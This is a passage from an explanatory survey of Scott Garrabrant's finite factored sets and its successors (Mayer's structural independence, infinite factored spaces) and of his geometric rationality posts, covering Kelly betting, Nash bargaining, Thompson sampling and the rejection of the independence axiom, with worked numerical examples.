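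Some readers found the definitions harder than they needed to be. Garrabrant described a set's factors as partitions of the set. In a chat during the 2021 talk, John Wentworth said it was easier to think of a set with a coordinate system, where each factor is one coordinate. Kumar preferred to treat a partition as a function that assigns a value to each world, like a measurement.

Mayer rebuilt the theory along these lines in his bachelor's thesis, which he presented in *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets* (2023). He starts with the factors, multiplies them together to get the set of worlds, and studies functions on that set. He also proved that inference is decidable, which Garrabrant had left as an open problem. Given a finite list of which questions are independent and which aren't, you may want to know whether one question must come before another. Checking factored sets one at a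 time might never end, because sets of any size might fit the list. Mayer showed that some procedure always finishes with the right answer, though it may be too slow to use.

In the same thesis, Mayer translated causal graphs into his version of factored sets. He proved that the translation preserves the independences a graph implies, and that intervening on a variable by setting it from outside gives the same probabilities in the graph and the factored set.

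### Why deterministic relations defeat causal graphs

*Factored space models* is about situations where some variables are exact functions of others. For instance, the pixels of an image may determine the positions of the objects in it, and those positions may determine a coarser description of the scene.

A causal graph is supposed to match the data in two ways. Under the Markov condition, a variable is independent of every other variable that isn't downstream of it, once you know its parents (the variables with arrows pointing into it). Under the faithfulness condition, the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies.

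Suppose a camera photographs a ball that may be in any of four places on a shelf. The pixels determine the ball's position, and the position determines whether the ball is on the left or right side.

1. Once you know the position, you know the side, so the pixels can't tell you anything more about it. Given the position, the side is independent of the pixels.
2. Once you know the pixels, you also know the side. Given the pixels, the side is independent of the position.
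3. A graph never implies that two variables joined by an arrow are independent, whatever else you know. So in a faithful graph, no arrow can join the side to the pixels or to the position.
4. If no arrow touches the side, the Markov condition makes it independent of the position. But the position determines the side.

So no causal graph on these three variables can satisfy both conditions. In practice you would leave out one of the variables, which works well for many purposes, but then you have to choose the right level of detail before drawing the graph. Garrabrant and his co-authors wanted a model that could include all the levels at once.

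Earlier researchers had partly remedied this problem in causal graphs by adding deterministic variables and a modified rule for reading off independences. Mayer (2024), in *A Theory of Structural Independence*, points out that this rule doesn't use the function that determines each of these variables. Some inferences depend on that function, which a factored space does take into account.

### Structural independence

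A factored space begins with a family of background factors, and every variable is a function of them. A probability distribution factorizes over the space if it makes the background factors independent. In the camera example, the factors could be the ball's position and the lighting. The pixels depend on both, while the side depends only on the position. All three variables fit in one model without arrows.

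Two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factor. When you condition on something you have learned, the definition needs more care. Let *U* be the family of factors, *C* the set of outcomes that remain possible, and *J* a subset of the factors. The history of *X* given *C* is the smallest *J* that meets two requirements. The factors in *J* must determine *X* within *C*, and *C* must be a product of what it allows for the factors in *J* and what it allows for the others:

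$$U(C) = U_J(C) \times U_{\bar J}(C).$$

An example with two coins shows why the second requirement matters. Suppose you learn that they landed the same way, so only heads-heads and tails-tails remain. The first coin still determines its own result, but the remaining outcomes aren't a product, because a product would also include heads-tails and tails-heads. The history of each coin's result therefore has to include both coins. The histories overlap, as they should, because you can now infer either result from the other.

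*X* and *Y* are structurally independent given *Z* if their histories are disjoint for every value that *Z* can take. The main theorem of *Factored space models* connects this to probability. For variables with finitely many values,

$$\mathcal H(X \mid Z{=}z) \cap \mathcal H(Y \mid Z{=}z) = \varnothing \ \text{ for all } z \iff X \perp_P Y \mid Z \ \text{ for all } P,$$

where 𝓗 is the history and *P* runs over all distributions that factorize over the space. If the histories are disjoint, the variables are independent whatever probabilities the factors have. If the histories overlap, some choice of probabilities makes the variables dependent.

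The coins also show how variables can be independent by accident. If the second coin is fair and you have no other information, the coins match with probability 0.5 whether the first lands heads or tails, so the first coin is independent of whether they match. This independence isn't structural, because whether they match depends on both coins. If the second coin instead lands heads 90% of the time, a match is 90% likely when the first lands heads and 10% likely when it lands tails.

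The theorem generalises a classical result about d-separation, Pearl's rule for reading independences off a causal graph. Two variables are connected given a set *Z* of known variables if you can walk from one to the other along the arrows, in either direction, under one condition. The variables on the way that belong to *Z* must be exactly those where both adjacent arrows on the walk point into the variable. If no such walk exists, the two variables are d-separated, and they are independent given *Z* in every distribution that satisfies the Markov condition. Variables that aren't d-separated are dependent given *Z* in at least one such distribution.

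D-separation alone often doesn't determine an arrow's direction. If rain makes the ground wet and wet ground is slippery, a graph with both arrows reversed implies the same independences. Histories supply the direction. Mayer explains that when *Factored space models* translates a graph into a factored space, one variable is an ancestor of another exactly when its history is part of the other's. The independences and the ancestors together determine the whole graph. In this sense factored spaces include Pearl's graphs as a special case.

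Much of this was already in Garrabrant's 2021 work under other names. Structural independence is what he had called conditional orthogonality, and he had already proved the main theorem for finite factored sets. Mayer's bachelor's thesis had replaced partitions with functions and translated causal graphs. The 2024 paper combined these pieces and compared the result directly with causal graphs, using the vocabulary of causality researchers. Its argument about levels of abstraction also gave those researchers a reason to care, which an abstract theory of time order might not have.

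The paper's six authors included Garrabrant, who had left MIRI earlier that year. Mayer and Wache had both written about factored sets on the forum, and Sam Eisenstat had devised the unpublished Bayesian version of logical induction that Demski uses. The other two were Leon Lang and Holger Dell. The IT University of Copenhagen's research portal lists the 29-page paper among Dell's work as a preprint dated 3 December 2024, with no journal or conference given.

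### A cause inferred from two variables

Mayer's *A Theory of Structural Independence* also came out in December 2024, and he revised it in April 2025. He submitted a version as his master's thesis at the University of Bonn. His short forum summary, *A theory of structural independence*, highlights one example, which he adapted from Garrabrant's 2021 paper.

You usually can't tell from a causal graph which of two dependent variables causes the other, since an arrow in either direction fits the data. Mayer's example avoids this problem by using the sum of the two variables. Suppose you have data on what households spend on rent, *V*₁, and on everything else, *V*₂, and you find that total spending, *V*₁ + *V*₂, is independent of rent. Assume that this independence is structural.

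1. The histories of rent and total spending are then disjoint.
2. Rent equals total spending minus everything else, so every factor in rent's history must appear in the history of the total or in the history of other spending.
3. None of them can be in the history of the total, so they are all in the history of other spending.
4. Assume also that each variable in the causal model has some random influence of its own. Rent's own influence is then in the history of other spending, and it can only get there through rent.

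So rent is an ancestor of other spending in the causal graph. Households that pay more rent cut back elsewhere. The argument works even if the full model contains unobserved variables, but it depends on knowing that the total is a sum, a kind of information that the earlier rule for deterministic variables ignores. Mayer proves the result for any operation that can be undone the way subtraction undoes addition.

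The inference depends heavily on the assumption that the independence is structural. Suppose the arrow runs the other way, from other spending to rent. Measure both variables as differences from their averages, and let other spending follow a bell curve with variance 4. Let rent be −0.5 times other spending, plus independent bell-shaped noise with variance 1. Rent then has variance 2, and its covariance with other spending is −2. These cancel, so rent is independent of total spending even though other spending drives rent. With a noise variance of 1.1, they would not cancel. Mayer excludes such cases by requiring the distribution to be in "general position", which means that the independence must survive changes in the probabilities of the background factors.

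This assumption is reasonable if nothing has tuned the numbers, and ordinary causal discovery relies on a similar one. But real data can't establish that an independence is exact. A noise variance of 1.01 would look much the same in a modest sample, and the inference would then give the wrong direction. Mayer calls the example a toy setting. He expects his theorem to lead to better methods of causal discovery, but the example shows only that such an inference is possible in principle.

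### Infinite versions

Garrabrant's 2021 results covered only finite sets, so they couldn't handle an endless series of coin tosses or a quantity that varies continuously. He had suggested three ways to extend them. The forum contributor Diffractor followed one of these most closely in *Countably Factored Spaces* (2021), which allows a countably infinite list of factors. The construction works for compact metric spaces, a large class that includes the set of all infinite strings of bits. It restricts which partitions you may use and which sets you may condition on, but histories and time order then work much as before.

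Diffractor could prove only the half of the main theorem which says that orthogonality implies independence in every suitable distribution. Garrabrant's proof of the other half depends on properties of polynomials that fail with infinitely many variables. Filan had found a different extension with help from another forum contributor. According to Diffractor, Filan proved both halves. His version allows countably infinite sets but only finitely many factors, so it can describe a pair of whole numbers, for example, but not an endless series of tosses. Filan and Diffractor had both joined the discussion at Garrabrant's talk.

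Mayer took up the general case in three posts in October and November 2023. The first ruled out the obvious approach with a counterexample. When you condition on a continuous variable, each exact value usually has probability zero, so you have to condition on smaller and smaller ranges around it. In a later version of the example, conditioning leaves four possible points at the corners of a rectangle. A rectangle is a product, so under the finite definition the two coordinates should be independent. But outcomes aren't equally dense around the four points. With the settings Mayer illustrates, the corners have weights in the ratio 1 : 1 : 1 : 15/16. Each coordinate then takes its first value with a probability of about 0.508. If the coordinates were independent, both would take their first values with probability 0.258, but the actual probability is 0.254.

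Mayer solved this by letting the history vary from outcome to outcome and fixing in advance which events have probability zero. He proved the main theorem for this definition in *The fundamental theorem for measurable factor spaces* (2023). A commenter there was happy to see "slow but steady progress" and suggested he start by telling readers why they should care. *A Theory of Structural Independence* extends the theorem to any family of independent factors, including infinite ones, and proves both halves.

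### What became of Garrabrant's follow-up projects

In 2021 Garrabrant listed several projects that could follow from finite factored sets. The extension to infinite sets has the clearest result, since Mayer's theorem covers far more than the original finite sets. Garrabrant had hoped that infinite factored sets would also be useful in physics. Mayer's theory allows the continuous quantities that a physical model would need, but Mayer applies it only to causal models.

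Another project was a program to search for the time orders consistent with a given set of independences. Mayer's decidability proof shows that such a program is possible, but to be useful it would also have to run quickly and handle independences estimated from limited data.

Garrabrant also proposed a variant called symmetric factored sets and a categorical version of the theory, in which maps would relate factored sets to one another much as morphisms relate Cartesian frames. Mayer lists neither among the additions in his bachelor's thesis, and Diffractor's and Filan's extensions were about infinity.

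Garrabrant intended finite factored sets to help with embedded agency too, but the later papers deal much more with variables than with agents. Someone applying this work to Emmy would still have to decide which functions of the background factors count as her choices and which as her observations.

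## What is geometric rationality?

Geometric rationality is a family of decision methods that multiply possible results together where standard decision theory adds them up. In *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) loosely defined it as a cluster of techniques that tend to maximize the geometric expectation of natural features of the world or the self, such as money. His examples were Nash bargaining, Kelly betting, Thompson sampling and, "arguably", Bayesian updating. These methods are all much older than his posts, in which he argues that they are closely related and that people should trust this way of thinking more than they do.

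Garrabrant had planned to work on the posts in December 2022, but he rushed most of them out in a week of November after FTX collapsed. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Garrabrant thought people in the movement suddenly needed these ideas. He wanted them to be able to have fun without feeling guilty, and to keep calculations about astronomical payoffs from dominating their plans.

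### Multiplying instead of adding

The geometric expectation of a quantity *X* is

$$\mathbb{G}[X] = \exp\big(\mathbb{E}[\log X]\big) = \prod_x x^{P(x)}.$$

The geometric expectation is the product of the possible values, each raised to the power of its probability. If you have equal chances of getting $4 and $9, the ordinary expectation is $6.50 and the geometric expectation is √(4 × 9) = $6. The geometric expectation is never higher than the ordinary one.

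If *X* has any chance of being 0, its geometric expectation is 0. With a one-in-a-million chance, for example, one of the factors in the product is 0 to the power of 0.000001, which is still 0. Someone who maximizes a geometric expectation will therefore refuse any risk of ruin, however small, as long as some alternative avoids it. Negative values have no logarithm, so the method only works for quantities that can't fall below zero.

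The same option always maximizes both the geometric expectation and the expected logarithm, and most textbooks use the logarithm. Garrabrant prefers the geometric expectation because it is measured in dollars, whereas he can't say what a "log dollar" is.

| Method | What you are uncertain about | What you multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly betting | How the bet will turn out | Your wealth |
| Nash bargaining | Which person you are | Each person's expected utility |
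| Thompson sampling | Which hypothesis is true | Your chance of taking the action that the hypothesis ranks best |
| Log score | Which world is the real one | The probability you gave to that world |

### Kelly betting

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and you can bet on it at even money. If you stake a fraction *f* of your wealth on heads, your wealth is multiplied by 1 + *f* or by 1 − *f*. The two expectations of that factor are

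$$\mathbb{E} = 1 + 0.2f, \qquad \mathbb{G} = (1+f)^{0.6}(1-f)^{0.4}.$$

Staking everything gives the highest ordinary expectation, 1.2, but a geometric expectation of 0. Staking 20% gives an ordinary expectation of 1.04 and a geometric expectation of about 1.02, the highest possible. This stake is the Kelly bet, named after John Kelly of Bell Labs. For an even-money bet with a probability *p* of winning, the Kelly bet is a fraction 2*p* − 1 of your wealth. Staking half your wealth gives an ordinary expectation of 1.1 but a geometric expectation of only 0.97, so a typical run of such bets loses money.

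Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, calculated what happens to a player who starts with $25 and makes this bet 300 times. With the Kelly bet, the average final sum is about $3.2 million and the median is $10,504. Staking everything each time raises the average to about $14 trillion trillion, but the player ends with nothing unless the coin lands heads all 300 times, which has a probability of less than 1 in 10^66.

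The usual argument for Kelly betting is that after enough bets, a Kelly bettor will almost certainly be richer than someone who bets differently. Garrabrant's argument applies even to a single bet. Before the coin lands, you could turn out to be someone who sees heads or someone who sees tails. He treats these two possible selves as owning shares of your money in proportion to their probabilities. If you have $100 and heads has a 60% chance, the heads self owns $60 and bets it on heads, while the tails self owns $40 and bets it on tails. The bets partly cancel and leave $20 on heads, which is the Kelly bet. Staking the full $100 on heads would mean taking $40 from the tails self because the heads self could make better use of it.

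This shortcut works only if you can take either side of the bet at the same fair price. Suppose a winning dollar earns 95 cents. If you bet $60 on heads and $40 on tails, you end up with $117 after heads and $78 after tails. The two selves both pay the bookmaker's fee, so they can do better by agreeing on one smaller bet. The bet with the highest geometric expectation is $17.89 on heads, which still leaves you with $117 after heads but raises the amount after tails to $82.11.

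The argument won't persuade anyone who doubts that a merely possible person can own anything. But Kelly betting also gives the same net bet however you group the bettors, and this property doesn't depend on ownership. Imagine a second bettor with $100 who thinks the coin lands tails 90% of the time. She bets $80 on tails, so the two of you have a net bet of $60 on tails. A third bettor has $200 and thinks you are both equally likely to be right, so she thinks tails is 65% likely. Her Kelly bet is also $60 on tails. If you had each bet everything on the side you thought more likely, your bet and the second bettor's would have cancelled out, while the third bettor would have put $200 on tails.

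Suppose the coin lands heads. You have $120 and the second bettor has $20, a ratio of 6 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the third person should now favour your view over the second bettor's by the same ratio, because you gave heads a probability of 0.6 and the second bettor gave it 0.1. The third person now gives heads a probability of 37/70 and bets $8 of the remaining $140 on it. You bet $24 on heads and the second bettor bets $16 on tails, which is also a net bet of $8 on heads. So you can think of a single Bayesian reasoner as a group of hypotheses that bet against each other, somewhat like the traders in logical induction.

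Garrabrant compares this to proportional representation, under which nobody has a reason to fight over where to draw the boundaries between groups. He also uses it to explain why a cautious gambler might bet only half the Kelly amount. The gambler applies the Kelly rule to half of their money using their own estimate, and doesn't bet the other half because there they accept the market's odds.

### Nash bargaining

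Nash bargaining lets people with different preferences settle on one option by maximizing the product of their gains over what each would have without an agreement. Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, reached the same rule by imagining that you choose for a group without knowing which member you are. A utilitarian in that position maximizes the average of the members' expected utilities, and an egalitarian maximizes the lowest one. (He later said he meant preference utilitarianism, which tries to satisfy people's preferences rather than increase their welfare.) Both need a way to compare different people's utilities, and preferences don't supply one, because multiplying all of someone's utilities by ten doesn't change the preferences they describe.

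Suppose Ana and Ben are sharing a cake. Ana's utility is her share of it, and Ben's is ten times his share. The utilitarian gives the whole cake to Ben. The egalitarian gives Ana 10/11 of it, which makes their utilities equal. Both answers depend on the factor of ten, which is only a choice of units. The product of the utilities is highest when they split the cake evenly, and this stays true if you replace ten with any positive number.

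Garrabrant proved that you can rescale people's utilities so that the utilitarian and the egalitarian both accept the Nash solution, provided the group can choose at random between options and everyone can benefit at once. In the cake example, you count half a cake as 1 for each person. An even split then gives the highest minimum utility, and no other split has a higher total. When Caspar Oesterheld asked in the comments whether the Nash solution was the only outcome with this property, Garrabrant found a three-person case with many such outcomes and corrected his post. But he proved that the solution is unique if everyone must also end up with the same utility.

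Maximizing the product still requires a zero point for each person. Adding 5 to all of Ben's utilities lowers his zero point without changing his preferences. The product is then highest when Ana gets three quarters of the cake, because Ben counts as well off before he has eaten anything. In ordinary bargaining, the zero point is what each side would get if the talks failed. Someone choosing for a whole society, or for the parts of their own mind, may have no such fallback. Garrabrant suggested using some achievable default world but didn't say how to find it.

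*Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a December 2025 reconstruction of the theory, points out that grouping also matters more in bargaining than in betting. For example, two teams might each score 4 if they don't cooperate, where a team's score is the product of its members' gains. One joint plan would give them scores of 5 and 10, and another would give 7 and 7. A single bargain among all the members picks the first plan, because its scores multiply to 50, compared with 49 for the second. But if the teams bargain as teams, each counts only its improvement over 4, and the second plan wins because its improvements multiply to 9, compared with 6 for the first.

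### Fairness between parts of yourself

Garrabrant applies the same rule inside one person. A subagent here is a part of the person with its own goal, or a possible future self. Suppose two thirds of you wants to save the world and one third wants to play video games. Let *p* be the fraction of your time that you spend on saving the world. The weighted sum and the weighted product are

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\,p + \tfrac{1}{3}(1-p) \qquad\text{and}\qquad p^{2/3}(1-p)^{1/3}.$$

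The sum is highest at *p* = 1, so maximizing it gives all your time to the larger part of you. The product is zero at *p* = 0 and *p* = 1 and highest at *p* = 2/3, so maximizing it gives each part time in proportion to its weight.

Garrabrant then supposes you might be in any of five worlds, numbered 1 to 5 by how many units of good the same effort does there. If a single part of you wants to play games and doesn't care in which world, the product is highest when you play all the time in worlds 1 and 2 and never in the other three. He thinks this misdescribes the wish to play, because the part of you that wants to play in world 5 gets nothing from games in world 1. So he splits it into five parts, one for each world. In worlds 1 to 5, the best policy is now to spend 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 of your time, respectively, on saving the world. This does as much good in total as spending two thirds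 of your time on it everywhere, and it leaves more time for games.

Both policies follow from the same formula. They differ only in how many parts you count and what each part cares about, and you have to decide both before you can use the formula.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is a way to act while you are still learning which actions are good. You choose each action with the probability, given what you know so far, that it is the best one. In *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation*, Garrabrant derives this from a geometric expectation. Each hypothesis *h* about the world has a probability *P*(*h*) and a favourite action *a*ₕ. You pick the action probabilities *q* that maximize

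$$\prod_h q(a_h)^{P(h)}.$$

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the left path is better and a 30% chance that the right one is. Always going left gives you the highest chance of taking the better path, 0.7. But the product is then 0, because you have no chance of taking the right path if it is the better one. The product is highest when you go left 70% of the time.

Thompson sampling lets you keep learning. Suppose one hypothesis is correct about everything except that it predicts wolves will eat you if you go right. If you give this hypothesis enough weight and maximize expected reward, you never go right, so you never find out that there are no wolves. The standard remedy is to act at random occasionally. But if your random choices become rarer over time, a hypothesis that predicts wolves only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on can keep enough weight to control what you do on those days. With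 Thompson sampling, the probability of taking the right action converges to 1, provided the true hypothesis started with some probability and the best action is better by a clear margin.

The toy model assumes that you get reliable feedback and care only about the current day's reward. If the wolves are real, a Thompson sampler will sometimes go right, and in the model it then has one bad day. Outside the model, the wolves might kill it. Kosoy's agenda tries to deal with this problem of traps.

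In geometric rationality, a hypothesis influences your choices in proportion to its probability, however large a reward it predicts. A hypothesis with a probability of 1% controls 1% of your choices, whether the predicted reward is a dollar or a galaxy. This protects you from "Pascal's mugging", in which someone gets you to do what they want by promising an enormous but very unlikely reward.

Thompson sampling uses ordinary expected reward to find the best action under each hypothesis, and settles only the disagreement between hypotheses geometrically. Nash bargaining similarly takes ordinary expectations for each person and multiplies across people. Garrabrant calls the dividing line the AM-GM boundary, after the arithmetic and geometric means. On his account, parts inside the line may exploit each other for the sake of the total, but parts on different sides must get their share. If you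 draw the line around everything, you are back to maximizing expected reward and avoiding wolves that aren't there. Drawing it too tightly may leave you choosing actions in proportion to their value, without really maximizing anything. He says the right place depends on context and offers no rule for finding it.

### The log score and Bayesian updating

A forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If you think heads is 60% likely and report a probability *q* for heads, the geometric expectation of the probability you gave to the result is *q*^0.6 (1 − *q*)^0.4. This is highest at *q* = 0.6, so you do best by reporting what you believe. If you maximized the ordinary expectation instead, you would report that heads was certain.

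Garrabrant derives Bayesian updating from the same idea. In the hidden-number example from the start of this account, 0, 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose you learn that the number is small, meaning 0 or 1. Your new beliefs must give 2 and 3 a probability of zero, which makes the geometric expectation under your old beliefs zero however you divide the probability between 0 and 1. Garrabrant avoids this by requiring "small" to have a probability of at least *b* and letting *b* approach 1. The best probabilities for 0 and 1 then approach 4/7 and 3/7, the same values that Bayes' rule gives.

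He admits this is a needlessly complicated way to state Bayes' rule. It becomes more useful when you learn something other than the fact that an event occurred. Suppose you find out that whether the number is small has nothing to do with whether it is even. Your old probability for "small" was 0.7 and for "even" 0.6, so "small and even" should have been 0.42 instead of 0.4. Maximizing the geometric expectation over all beliefs that make the two questions independent gives 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12 for the four numbers.

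### What was already known

Haghani and Dewey trace the logarithm in Kelly's formula back to Daniel Bernoulli, who used a utility function to explain why people won't pay much for a lottery with an infinite expected payout. On that view, the logarithm describes how much you value money, and you are still maximizing expected utility. Garrabrant derives the logarithm from fairness between possible selves, so it applies even if every dollar is worth the same to you. If your utility is already roughly logarithmic in money, his argument implies that you should take the logarithm a second time and bet even less. He calls this "not entirely crazy" but isn't sure he endorses it.

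Engineers who allocate capacity in communication networks know the Nash product as proportional fairness. An allocation is proportionally fair if no change to it would make the members' percentage gains and losses add up to more than zero. If you move a tenth of the cake from Ben's half to Ana's, she gains 20% and he loses 20%, so the total is zero.

The less familiar account of Thompson sampling also had a precedent. In *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, Ortega and Braun (2008) imagined a set of experts, each suited to a different environment, and looked for the agent that differs least from the right expert on average. They measured the difference by relative entropy, which is an expected logarithm. The best agent picks an expert at random, according to the experts' current probabilities, and follows that expert. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Controller for Undiscounted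 Markov Decision Processes* (2010) describes this as a form of probability matching. If every expert always recommends a single action, Ortega and Braun's criterion is the same as Garrabrant's for any one choice.

The sequence therefore contains little new mathematics. It adds a shared notation, which makes it easy to see that a bettor and a bargainer are solving the same kind of problem, and a reason for Kelly betting that doesn't depend on making many bets. The AM-GM boundary is also useful because it identifies a choice that was implicit in each of the older methods.

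### Do people naturally think this way?

Garrabrant also suggests that evolution has inclined humans towards geometric rationality, and that ideas popular among rationalists and effective altruists have pushed people away from it. If Kelly bettors end up with nearly all the money, natural selection might favour creatures that behave like them. He adds that people tend to avoid risk and to match probabilities, for instance by guessing heads 60% of the time when a coin lands heads 60% of the time.

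This is thin evidence. Ordinary expected utility also explains why people avoid risk, if each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. People offered the bet in the Kelly example also don't follow the Kelly rule. Haghani and Dewey gave 61 people, mostly students of economics and finance and young finance professionals, $25 each and half an hour to bet on a coin they knew to be 60% heads. They could keep up to $250 of their winnings. Eighteen staked everything on a single flip, and 28% of the group went bust. The average stake was 15%, close to the Kelly bet, but individual players swung between betting too little and too much.

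In *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy*, Viswanathan (2016) replied that large bets can be rational if players count the money they have outside the game. Someone with $1,000 in the bank who applies Kelly's rule to all her money would want to stake $205 on the first flip, so she should bet the whole $25. But this can't explain why two thirds of the players bet on tails at least once, or why some staked everything on it. The players who bet on tails most often tended to do so just after a run of heads, which looks more like the gambler's fallacy than probability matching.

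Garrabrant blames four ideas for pulling people away from geometric methods, and he answers each of them:

- If the world may end soon, there isn't time for long-run arguments or for exploration. He replies that his case for Kelly betting covers a single bet, and that people shouldn't abandon a strategy they have practised all their lives in the last round.
- Someone who contributes a tiny part of a huge total should maximize the ordinary expectation. If you are betting $1,000 for a movement that has a billion, losing it hardly changes the logarithm of the movement's wealth. Garrabrant replies that many donors reason alike, so their bets may all fail together.
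- Utility theory rules out a strict preference for choosing at random, which Nash bargaining sometimes recommends. He responds by rejecting the theory's axioms in *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*.
- People who expect to fail at saving the world have a reason to gamble. He answers that their best hope is to be wrong about this, and in that case they shouldn't be taking large risks on their own.

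He warned readers that his case was "far from sound" and that some of the arguments were rather weak. He thought the data on evolution would probably provide the best test of the claim, but he hadn't looked into it deeply. In the last post he admitted that many of the posts had been propaganda and hadn't drawn attention to the theory's flaws, such as the missing zero points. "I don't have the math," he wrote, adding that he had no unified theory, only a reaction to a flawed one and a suggestion of where another might develop.

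## Is it rational to give up the independence axiom, and who has followed Garrabrant?

Nash bargaining sometimes tells a group to toss a coin even though it could simply pick one of the options. Someone who maximizes expected utility never needs to do that. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey four axioms acts as if they were maximizing the expected value of some utility function, so Garrabrant had to reject at least one of the four. The axioms are about lotteries, which give each possible outcome a probability:

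- Completeness: you prefer one of any two lotteries, or you are indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C.
- Continuity: if you prefer A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of a third lottery into both A and B never changes which of them you prefer.

If ⪯ means "is no better than", independence requires that for all lotteries A, B and C, and every probability *p* below 1,

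$$A \preceq B \iff pC + (1-p)A \preceq pC + (1-p)B.$$

This is the axiom Garrabrant rejects.

### How a coin toss can beat both outcomes

Suppose Ana and Ben have one concert ticket between them, and each has a utility of 1 for going and 0 for staying at home. If either simply takes the ticket, the geometric mean of their utilities is √(1 × 0) = 0. If they toss a fair coin for it, each has an expected utility of 0.5 and the geometric mean is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, so as a pair they strictly prefer the toss.

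The independence axiom forbids this. The pair are indifferent between "Ana goes" and "Ben goes". If a 50% chance of "Ana goes" is mixed into both, the first is still "Ana goes" for certain and the second becomes the coin toss. The axiom therefore requires the pair to be indifferent between "Ana goes" and the coin toss.

Garrabrant calls a preference geometrically rational if there is a probability distribution *P* over utility functions, with values in some fixed interval such as 0 to 1, for which

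$$L \preceq M \iff \mathbb{G}_{U\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_{O\sim L}[U(O)] \;\le\; \mathbb{G}_{U\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_{O\sim M}[U(O)].$$

You take the ordinary expectation over outcomes *O* for each utility function, and then the geometric expectation across the utility functions. If all of *P*'s weight is on a single utility function, the result is ordinary expected utility, so every expected-utility maximizer counts as geometrically rational. Garrabrant meant the definition only for this argument and didn't think it was good enough for general use.

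The definition fits Nash bargaining better than Kelly betting. As Garrabrant told a commenter, a Kelly bettor maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, which is itself a utility function, so Kelly betting satisfies independence. (It violates continuity if ruin is possible, because no mixture that includes a chance of ruin is as good as having a single dollar.)

### The couple who might move to California

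Garrabrant's own case against the axiom is about a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are choosing a city to live in for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would much prefer to either city and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. Garrabrant gave no utilities, but these fit his story:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
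|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Product | 3 | 4 | 10 |

If California weren't a possibility, the couple would choose Boston. Now suppose they have to decide in advance where to go if the offer doesn't come. With Atlanta as the fallback, Alice's expected utility is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2 and Bob's is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2, so the product is 9.24. With Boston as the fallback, they get 2 and 4.4, and the product is 8.8, so they choose Atlanta. Bob will probably get what he wants, and it seems fair for Alice to have her way if he doesn't. But adding the same 80% chance of California to both options has reversed their preference, which independence forbids.

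The standard argument for independence is that people who violate it can fall for a Dutch book. Suppose the offer doesn't come, and someone then says the couple can switch to Boston for a penny. If they compare the two cities afresh, they will pay. If they had already paid to make Atlanta the fallback instead of Boston, they will have paid twice to end up where they started.

Garrabrant replies that the couple wouldn't pay the second time. They are updateless, so they do what they would have committed to before they learned about the job, and Bob accepts Atlanta because he does so well in the worlds where he gets the offer. Garrabrant thinks this applies even if they never discussed a fallback. If the California job vanished overnight, they could still ask what they would have agreed to beforehand and do it.

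This stops the Dutch book, but the couple must keep giving weight to a job they know Bob will never have. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* adds that such an agent must track which plan it is carrying out and can't treat each decision in isolation. Anyone who thinks only the remaining options matter will see this as the mistake the axiom is meant to prevent. *The Case for Convexity* claims more broadly that no utility function over lotteries leads to a Dutch book, but a reader pointed out that the post had shown only one agent escaping one Dutch book.

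### Do Alice and Bob really violate the axiom?

One commenter suggested giving the couple a single utility function that depends on whether Bob got the offer. "Atlanta after no offer" is then a different outcome from plain "Atlanta", so the couple can rank it above "Boston after no offer" without violating independence.

This works for any single probability of an offer. But with the utilities above, the couple choose Atlanta as their fallback if the chance of an offer is more than 25%, and Boston if it is less. So the utility of "Atlanta after no offer" would have to depend on how likely the offer had been. You could include that probability in the description of the outcome too, but if outcomes can include everything about how someone reached a decision, independence no longer rules anything out. The commenter also thought an agent should care about events in the world, and found it strange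 for its preferences to depend on its own beliefs. That complaint is harder to answer.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved in the 1950s that independence has large consequences for groups. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* lists this result, the social-aggregation theorem, as one of his three arguments for adding up people's utilities. Suppose every member of a group maximizes expected utility and so does the group as a whole. Suppose also that whenever all the members think *x* is at least as good as *y*, the group does too. As Diffractor, in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, states the result, the group's utility must then be

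$$U = b + \sum_i a_i U_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0.$$

So the group has to give each member a fixed weight and maximize the weighted sum. If Ana's weight is even slightly larger than Ben's, she gets the ticket. If the weights are equal, the group doesn't care whether she gets it, he gets it, or they toss a coin.

Closed Limelike Curves, a pseudonymous critic of Garrabrant, takes this to show that the utilitarian sum is the only rational way for a group to choose. But the theorem assumes that the group itself obeys independence, so it can't settle whether the group should. The forum author StrivingForLegibility suggests reading the theorem as an impossibility result. On this reading, a group that obeys the axioms can't represent a voluntary agreement to split something its members value linearly, because no set of weights would be acceptable to all of them.

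Wei Dai had already made a similar point about AIs that want to merge. One AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, and the other gets 1 if at least 60% becomes staples. If they build a successor that maximizes the sum of their utilities, it will pursue whichever goal is even slightly more likely to succeed. The AI with the other goal gets nothing, so it won't agree to the merger. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might be willing to merge only into an "irrational" one.

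Someone replied that the AIs could toss a coin they both trusted and then build an AI that pursued the winner's goal. The new AI would be an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. The fairness would come entirely from the agreement to toss the coin, and no agent would have to prefer a lottery to both of its outcomes.

### Preferences or procedures?

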